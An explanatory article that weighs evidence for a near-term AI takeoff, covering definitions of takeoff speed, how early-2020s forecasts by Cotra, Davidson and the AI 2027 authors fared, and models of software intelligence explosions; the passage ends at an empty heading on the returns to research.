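# Is a near-term AI takeoff still plausible? The evidence from AI progress and adoption

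## What do people mean by an AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it. The starting point is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as drafting a contract or planning an experiment. The end point is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. There is no agreed test for either. Some forecasters define AGI much more strictly than others, so a predicted date for it is not much use until the forecaster explains what would count.

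People who expect a quick passage from AGI to superintelligence mostly expect it to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. How fast a takeoff would go is separate from when it would start. Someone who expects AGI only in 2070 might think superintelligence would follow within a month, while someone who expects AGI next year might think it would take another forty years. A near-term takeoff is one that begins by roughly the end of 2030, about four years from December 2026.

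### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). (Some writers date the paper to 1964 or 1966. Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to his own note, which the blog flyingpenguin reprints in *Good 1964*.)

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess about its successors because ultraintelligent machines would be designing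 them. He also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they repeat the line, though Gizmodo includes it.

The first step of this argument is hard to fault, since a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. But an explosion doesn't "unquestionably" follow, because the definition doesn't fix how long each round of design takes. Suppose every generation improves on the last by the same amount. If the first round takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, any number of generations fits inside two years. If the rounds take one year, then two, then four and so on, the machines keep improving themselves forever, but progress slows to a crawl. Both are recursive self-improvement,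 but only the first is an explosion. Which one real AI research resembles depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before.

Good's machine also arrives all at once, already better than everyone at everything. Researchers now tend to picture something more gradual. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over pieces of research under human direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research alone. They considered recursive improvement possible but disagreed about when it would come.

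On a gradual path, it is hard to say when the loop begins. AI companies already use their best models to help build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see this as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see it as ordinary tooling, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. The report came from a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 for company researchers, forecasters and policy experts. The participants kept talking past one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed.

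### Three questions that people run together

Separating three questions clears up much of the confusion about AI takeoff: when AI will do AI research without needing people, whether progress will then accelerate, and how soon the wider economy will change.

The answer to the first question depends heavily on what "automated" means. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a loose definition, AI that can meaningfully contribute to developing the most advanced models. They contrast it with a stricter one, AI that could replace any remote research worker at the leading companies. AI could meet the loose definition years before the strict one.

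The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first, the automated coder, as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a higher bar, the superhuman AI researcher, as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. These definitions avoid arguments about whether a machine is "generally" intelligent, but outsiders have to guess what a company would do in a situation it has not yet faced.

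Suppose that by 2029 AI does every research job at some leading company, with the output of a hundred thousand tireless scientists. Progress still might not speed up. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, all that labour may barely maintain the old rate of progress, or AI's abilities may level off. Toner and colleagues call this the fizzle, in which research becomes increasingly automated but each unit of effort and computing power yields too little to drive the next round of advances.

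Progress may also be very rapid without research ever becoming fully automated. Human researchers might repeatedly find that the next advance needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. AI would then take over the old tasks while people move on to new ones, which the workshop report calls an "expanding pie".

Even if AI research were fully automated and progressed quickly, the economy could stay much as it was for a while. An AI system that excels at writing training code would not necessarily know how to run a factory. It may need large amounts of data on each new job, and frontier companies are far better placed to collect data on AI research than on anything else. Many fields also advance by trial and error, with each experiment shaped by the results of the last. Better design cannot shorten a drug trial that must follow patients for five years. Some of the workshop's participants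 thought such obstacles would cause a long lag, while others found it self-evident that AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things as well. The report also warns that research could accelerate enormously inside a company with few outward signs until the resulting systems were used outside it.

Finally, if AI research stalled tomorrow, banks, insurers and hospitals might still spend the next fifteen years reorganising themselves around existing models, and the economy might look very different by the end. In that case, the answer to the third question would be yes and the answer to the other two would be no. Figures on how many firms use AI therefore bear directly only on the third question, and using them to answer either of the others requires a further argument.

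### Slow, moderate and fast

The best-known scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, as AI Impacts summarises it in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*. For Bostrom, the takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has access to modern tools and information. It ends when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined, a much higher bar than most people's idea of superintelligence. The system may pass what he calls the crossover between these two points, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement.

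He chose the three bands by how much time people would have to respond. A slow takeoff leaves time to negotiate treaties and train new experts. In a moderate one, people can respond, but mostly with the institutions they already have. In a fast one, they have to rely on preparations made beforehand.

No published statistic measures takeoff speed on Bostrom's scale. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an alternative based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. He defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

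Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in modern times. Doubling in one year means growth of 100 percent. If output grew by 10, 15, 22 and 30 percent in successive years, roughly doubling, and then by 100 percent in the fifth, Christiano would call the takeoff slow. He would call it fast if growth in the first four years were 4, 5, 6 and 10 percent, because output would have risen by only 27 percent before it doubled in one year.

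Christiano used "slow" to mean something closer to "smooth". An economy that doubles in four years and then again in one is still transformed within about five, which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the word for this reason, and adds that a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner than an abrupt one, because weaker AI systems would already be speeding things up along the way.

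AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched estimates of past world output for growth that would have failed a version of Christiano's test scaled up to longer periods. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as four thousand years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming, though the records are sparse. By these estimates, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first such event in five thousand years.

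*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a problem with using output as the measure of takeoff. AI could improve steadily and still cause a sudden jump in the economic statistics. In an invented example, AI-driven production begins as 0.05 percent of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total output rises by about 3 percent in the first year, 7 in the second and 43 in the third, and in the fourth it nearly quadruples. The AI sector grows at the same rate throughout, but at first it is too small to have much effect on the total. When the fourth year begins, output is only about 60 percent above its starting level. This counts as fast under Christiano's test because no four-year doubling has come first, and a statistician watching world output would have had little warning.

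### Effective compute, time horizon and other yardsticks

Because output may lag so far behind, most of the current argument uses measures that lie closer to the technology.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. If a company trains its next model with four times the computation, and its new methods need only half as much computation for the same result, effective compute rises eightfold. A takeoff model published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses this quantity to measure the length of a takeoff. Its best estimate is that AI able to do all tasks would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. Crossing that gap would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year.

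A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. A model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take people two hours has a 50 percent time horizon of two hours, even if it finishes each one in five minutes. Its 80 percent horizon will be shorter, perhaps twenty-five minutes, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

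The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, into one score. A single benchmark can't show further improvement once models get nearly everything right, and an old model and a new one may never have taken the same test. The index addresses both problems by accounting for how hard each benchmark is. Suppose model A scores 90 percent on an easy benchmark and 10 percent on a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard one and scored 40 percent. B gets the higher index score. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal version called the AECI.

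We can use any such yardstick to calculate the pace of progress, which is how fast overall AI capability is rising compared with its earlier rate. If the best score used to climb ten points a year and now climbs ten points in six months, the pace is 2, and each calendar year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate. For example, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the 50 percent time horizon was doubling around every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically, and concluded that progress by this measure was maybe 50 percent faster than before.

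A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause, since a company could also speed up by buying more chips. Anthropic's safety policy makes this distinction. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two parts. Overall capability must be rising, or be about to rise, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The extra speed must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

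Labour uplift, the measure people most often mistake for the pace of progress, is how many times faster researchers or engineers work with AI than without it. An engineer who uses AI to do thirty hours' work in ten has an uplift of 3. Lifland and colleagues base their forecast on the excess over 1, which they assume keeps doubling, so an uplift of 1.5 rises to 2, then 3, then 5.

Uplift is always larger than the speed-up it produces, because research needs more than labour. For example, a project might take ten weeks, with five spent writing code and five spent waiting for experiments to run on shared chips. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the coding takes one week and the whole project takes six. The engineers have an uplift of 5, but the project is only about 1.7 times faster. Even with infinitely fast coding, the project would take five weeks, so the speed-up could never exceed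 2 unless something also shortened the wait.

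## What did forecasters expect in the early 2020s, and how have they fared?

Between 2020 and 2023, a few researchers published forecasts of AGI and takeoff with enough dates and numbers to check. Their median dates for AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2050s. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It is usually later than the year the forecaster considers most likely, because AGI could arrive late by many more years than it could arrive early.

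### Forecasts built on computing power

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of the period in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), but warned that its numbers were still "very much in flux". She was forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, which roughly means software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable.

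She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then used the yearly growth in effective compute to work out when it would arrive. She counted the computation in FLOPs, or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, had taken about 10^23 of them.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra made several estimates based on biology. One started from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the computation that animal brains had performed over evolutionary history. According to the research group Epoch AI, she spread 90 percent of her confidence across these estimates and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Her median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI was around 2050.

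Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, finds that most of Cotra's forecast held up. Companies spent about as much on chips as she had expected, the chips got cheaper about as fast, and AI did improve mainly because companies trained it with more computation. Her large mistake was to expect the efficiency of algorithms to rise by about 30 percent a year, when it roughly tripled each year. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, her rate would multiply effective compute by about 600, and the actual rate would multiply it by about 140,000.

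The mistake goes back to a single paper about AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computation, so the computation needed had halved about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, since researchers could not yet work on it directly. Later work found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains on easy tasks like AlexNet's, but many remain at the frontier. Cotra had said that her estimate of this rate was the part of her model she had spent the least time on. Her model still gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now favour, which is hard to reconcile with so much doubt about one of its main inputs.

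Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published, kept Cotra's framework but added AI's own contribution to research. It estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, this took about twelve years if AI did none of the research and about five if it did a growing share. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the ranges he thought plausible, the median was about three years. A tenth of the runs gave less than ten months, and another tenth gave more than twelve years.

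The same model moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Davidson thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year of AGI, because software efficiency was already doubling about once a year and he expected AGI to multiply the research effort on it more than tenfold.

Davidson's date has fared much like Cotra's, and for the same reason. When John Crox updated the model in 2025, it gave a date of around 2030. Measured growth in computing power and algorithms alone moved the date to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's own estimate that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which is much harder to verify. Davidson's forecast of a three-year takeoff remains untested. The three years begin when AI can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks, and Davidson acknowledged that this share would be hard to measure in practice.

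### A sudden jump or a steady climb?

Davidson's model assumes that AI improves continuously as effective compute grows. Paul Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff uses world output, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued at length in 2021 about whether AI would improve this way. Yudkowsky responded live to Christiano's essay that September, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript in November.

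Christiano thought the real disagreement was about the years before superintelligence. He argued that if AI improves steadily, before anyone has a system that can transform the world, someone will have a slightly worse one that is already changing it a great deal. A "slow" takeoff therefore means AI has large effects sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from 2021.

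Yudkowsky expected progress to depend on insights that could not be predicted from trend lines. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, but a graph of earlier machines would not have helped much in predicting when. He objected to Cotra's method for the same reason, and thought some new approach would make her calculations irrelevant.

The two had trouble finding evidence that both would accept. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky that September, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best go players in 2016. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of the quality of chess programs over time, and whether the arrival of neural networks would stand out on it. In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only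 100,000 frames of play, seemed to falsify Christiano's view of modern AI outright, if the report was true. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had called another result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano.

Single results like these are weak evidence, since a surprising leap on one game is compatible with steady progress overall. The trends of the following five years are better evidence, and so far they fit Christiano's view better. Astral Codex Ten finds only two sharp accelerations in the main measures. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons did so around 2024, when companies started having models reason at length before answering. The second acceleration matters, but it did not make the older measures useless in the way Yudkowsky had predicted.

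Yudkowsky did better on dates. He had argued that AGI would come well before the 2050s, because either existing methods would lead to it quickly or people would find new ones. His main worry was a jump once AI becomes good enough to improve itself, and we can't tell from smooth progress before then whether it will stay smooth afterwards. Christiano's test is also unresolved, since world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one year.

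### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote out one plausible future year by year in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He based each year on the one before. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described entertaining but erratic chatbots in 2022 and models costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train in 2023. By 2025, it would be fashionable to let models run longer before answering, in what he called bureaucracies, where several copies write notes and pass work to one another. In 2026, AI assistants would finally become useful for serious work. The stock market would go wild, but economic growth would stay about the same.

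Much of this happened. Kokotajlo reviewed the essay with Clara Collier of Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had anticipated each step from models that predict text to chatbots, then to written reasoning, then to agents, which carry out tasks on their own. He thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

Kokotajlo was wrong about how companies would build agents. He expected them to train language models on games until the models could play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. An AI called Cicero was already playing it well in 2022, and companies built their agents by training models on coding, mathematics and web research. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but the factories ran late and the shortage got worse. His largest miss in the essay was predicting that AI-driven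 persuasion and censorship would divide the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong about this, though he isn't sure how much covert persuasion goes on.

Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that chip factories were only one example and that he had also predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive soon. He thought that, if anything, he had slightly underestimated how quickly people would take up AI.

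*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a different grader, checked 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marked 19 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous and 7 as wrong. The share marked wrong rose from one of nine for 2022 to five of sixteen for 2024. The evaluation took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. Both the predictions and the scores are rough, but few people in 2021 had written forecasts this detailed, and a vague forecast would have been much harder to prove wrong.

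### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published AI 2027, a longer scenario written in the same way. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Several newspapers later reported that the authors had been confident of these dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects these reports. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

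The scenario included many numerical predictions, so its pace could be compared with that of actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity had changed relative to its predicted pace. A figure that was supposed to double in six months but took a year would score 50 percent. They grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results in several ways, which gave overall figures between 58 and 66 percent. Their headline figure was about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

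The results behind the overall figure vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Time horizons were on pace by one comparison and at 66 percent of the predicted pace by another. The result depends on whether the comparison uses the originally published curve, which contained an error, or the corrected one.

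The scenario's progress from April 2025 to the start of 2027, a period of about 21 months, would take about 32 months at 65 percent of the pace. Its takeoff would then begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and they used their model to estimate that the takeoff would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By July 2026 new data had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. In August they gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Some of the increase may reflect changes in which predictions they counted. They dropped older ones, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been especially slow, and also dropped predictions about computing power in late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. This makes it hard to tell from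 the headline figures how much of the rise came from faster progress.

The score also leaves out most of what makes AI 2027 controversial, because it so far covers only the lead-up, when people still do most of the research. A scenario could be right about revenue in 2025 and still be wrong about what happens once AI runs the laboratory. The score also excludes the scenario's qualitative predictions. The authors judged most of these to be on pace in February, but by August they considered the section on mid-2026 more of a miss, mainly because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort as the scenario described.

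Having authors grade their own work is an obvious problem, since they choose what to measure and how to weigh it. For example, counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75 percent in February, or a median of 84. The authors published these figures too, but thought them less informative and led with a lower one. Some of the inputs are also their own estimates. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score of 17 percent for labour uplift came mostly from a change of mind about how large uplift had originally been. The qualitative predictions leave even more room for generous grading. The scenario had programmers instructing AI agents through the messaging services Slack and Teams. The authors saw little sign of this, but marked the prediction as correct in spirit because agents were working more independently.

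The authors published a spreadsheet of their grades, so outsiders can recalculate the results with different weights. An independent grading would be better, especially for the parts that rely on uplift estimates.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

While actual progress lagged behind the scenario, its authors changed their forecasts. The table gives their median dates for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the authors reported only that their medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

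| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

These changes are small compared with the earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median forecast was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, but it has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since November 2020. Lifland's was 2060 as recently as 2021.

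Other people's forecasts moved in the same direction during 2025. Wiblin (2026) describes how expectations of imminent AGI spread early in the year, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and then receded in the second half. The AI Futures Project's original model had put the full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, moved this to around 2032, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The group said that this correction had changed its views more than any new evidence about AI had.

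In response to new evidence, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons on coding tasks, measured by the evaluation organisation METR, were growing faster than either had expected. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time he used from five and a half months to four, and Lifland shortened his from five and a half to four and a half. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had also reached $2.5 billion in yearly revenue within nine months of its release.

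Kokotajlo's forecast also shifted because of a judgement call. He had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80 percent time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, a one-year horizon arrives a little over six months before a three-year one, so this change alone could explain perhaps a third of his shift. The authors moved their dates slightly earlier again in August.

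Some forecasters outside the project also found they had been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a 50 percent time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks. The best result at the time was about five hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated twelve. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was already much too conservative and that she now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She didn't take the twelve-hour estimate literally, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a capable model, and the estimate's margin of error ran from about 5 to 66 hours. But of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time.

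Ryan Greenblatt made a similar admission that spring in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), nearly doubling his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15 percent to just under 30. He had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now looked more like twenty times. He thought this was because AI can write its own tests for such work and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass. He also saw AI make poor choices whenever a task called for judgement, and its judgement was improving more slowly.

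Cotra's other predictions for 2026 have fared similarly unevenly. In January she had also listed ten feats, such as beating a Pokémon game and planning a wedding. She checked them in August with help from two AI models, and estimated in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. AI was far ahead of her expectations in mathematics, with several systems getting perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But it was nowhere near organising a wedding for a hundred guests, and she couldn't tell whether it could manage a child's birthday party. Cotra points out that she had picked feats partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Even so, several people whose views she respects had told her in January that her predictions were probably too bullish.

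## How could AI that does AI research make progress speed up?

If AI takes over AI research, progress could get faster and faster, or it could jump to a higher speed and then slow down. The outcome depends largely on whether AI adds to the research workforce faster than new ideas get harder to find.

### One trip around the loop

Suppose a company has an AI that can do every part of AI research as well as its human staff. It runs many copies, and together they find an algorithm that lets the AI do the same work with half the computation. The same chips can now run twice as many copies, and this larger workforce looks for further ways to improve the AI.

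This loop doesn't need new chips. Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can use better software almost immediately (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Researchers therefore often assume a fixed stock of chips and ask whether better software alone could make progress accelerate, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion.

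The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) On one set of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computation for each hour of useful work than today's models, but the first one might need far more.

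### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, explain the basic arithmetic in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes six papers, which the two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling took only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, progress would speed up, with the second doubling taking a month and a half and the third just over a month.

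The general rule depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If S is algorithmic efficiency and C is all the research effort so far, then in suitable units:

S = C^r

To double S, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If r is 1, total effort has to double, and if r is 0.5, it has to quadruple. Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But once AI does all the research, effort per month is proportional to S, so the workforce is also twice as large. Dividing the extra effort by the extra labour gives the time:

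next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls this outcome "foom", Ajeya Cotra's name for it, as opposed to a fizzle. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took three months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First three doublings | All ten doublings | Tenth doubling alone |
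|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 8 months | 19 months | 1 month |
| 1 | the same | 9 months | 30 months | 3 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 12 months | 160 months | 43 months |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times more efficient. That takes a little over a year and a half if r is 1.2, but more than thirteen years if r is 0.7. After three doublings, though, an explosion with r at 1.2 would be only a month ahead of steady growth, so a company might not know which path it was on.

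The formula also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, therefore adds a second number, p, such that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. The exponent then becomes p × (1/r − 1). Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but a low p makes both the acceleration and the slowdown more gradual. With their central value of 0.3 for p, the ten doublings would take about 26 months instead of 19 if r is 1.2, and about 46 months instead of 160 if r is 0.7.

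### The jump at full automation

The value of r determines how doubling times change after AI takes over research, but not how long the first doubling takes. If a company suddenly has hundreds of times as much research labour, the first doubling will probably come much sooner, even if later ones take longer.

To estimate the size of this jump, Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. In their model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress only 2.8 times faster, because they get in each other's way. Thinking 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times faster. Together, these make progress about 15 times faster. Five AI researchers also gave estimates in a survey. Their direct guesses about the total implied that software progress would be about 10 times faster, but their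 guesses about the separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 28 times.

Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32. They chose a lower figure than most of their methods gave, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. No one has worked in a laboratory like this, so all these numbers are educated guesses.

A jump of this kind could bring a lot of progress quickly even if it then fizzles. Eth and Davidson thought that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025. In one of their examples, full automation cuts this to one month at first, but r is only 0.7. The first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes 32 times better in about ten months. They think better software and more chips together were already improving AI by roughly that much each year.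 A company that stopped adding chips on the day it automated its research might therefore still get about a year of progress at the usual rate, starting with AI that could already do AI research.

Davidson and Houlden combined the jump with their estimates of r, p and how far software can improve. When they ran the model with values drawn from their ranges, it gave about a 60 percent chance of fitting at least three years' worth of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in at least ten. In their median case, with r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling initially takes about 97 percent as long as the one before, so almost all of the speed-up comes from the jump. In the first year, the size of the jump matters much more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

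In practice, the jump may happen over several years as AI takes over one research task after another. Davidson and Houlden also modelled this gradual version and reached the same broad conclusion.

### Retraining and other complications

In the equation, each discovery improves the AI researchers immediately. In practice, a way to run a model more cheaply might improve them within days, but a better training method helps only after the company has used it to train a new model. Chan and colleagues note that this training can take three months or more.

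The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time needed for one trip around the loop the "generation time". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that under the usual equations, AI's abilities can rise to infinity by a definite date. He proves that this is impossible if the generation time has a minimum, however large each improvement is. Even if the generation time shrinks towards zero, it may not shrink fast enough. For example, if successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit.

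Ord thinks a minimum time per generation is likely. He expects that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a fast but steady rate, and then level off as AI approached some limit. A minimum would rule out infinite growth, which hardly anyone expects, but it would still allow an extremely fast takeoff. For example, if the minimum were one month and each generation doubled efficiency, software would become about 4,000 times more efficient in a year.

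Companies could also shorten the generation time by using some of their efficiency gains to finish training sooner. In Eth and Davidson's example, if a two-month training run became 30 times more efficient, the company could finish it in a third of the time, about three weeks, and still have a tenfold gain to use for a more capable model. Companies could also improve an existing model by fine-tuning it, which is a shorter round of further training, or by giving it better tools. Ord doubts that the quickest of these methods would go far without changes to the model itself. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. The version of the August model that includes retraining gives similar results to the original.

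The equation mostly describes what Ord calls a labour explosion, in which AI becomes cheaper to run, and so more numerous, rather than more intelligent. A million mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would, so the equation could understate the effect of smarter AI. It also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that an intelligence explosion requires labour to be a good enough substitute for that computing power.

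AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the software. Progress would then slow once the other parts made up most of the cost of training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with the basic design of new models.

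### What past research suggests about r

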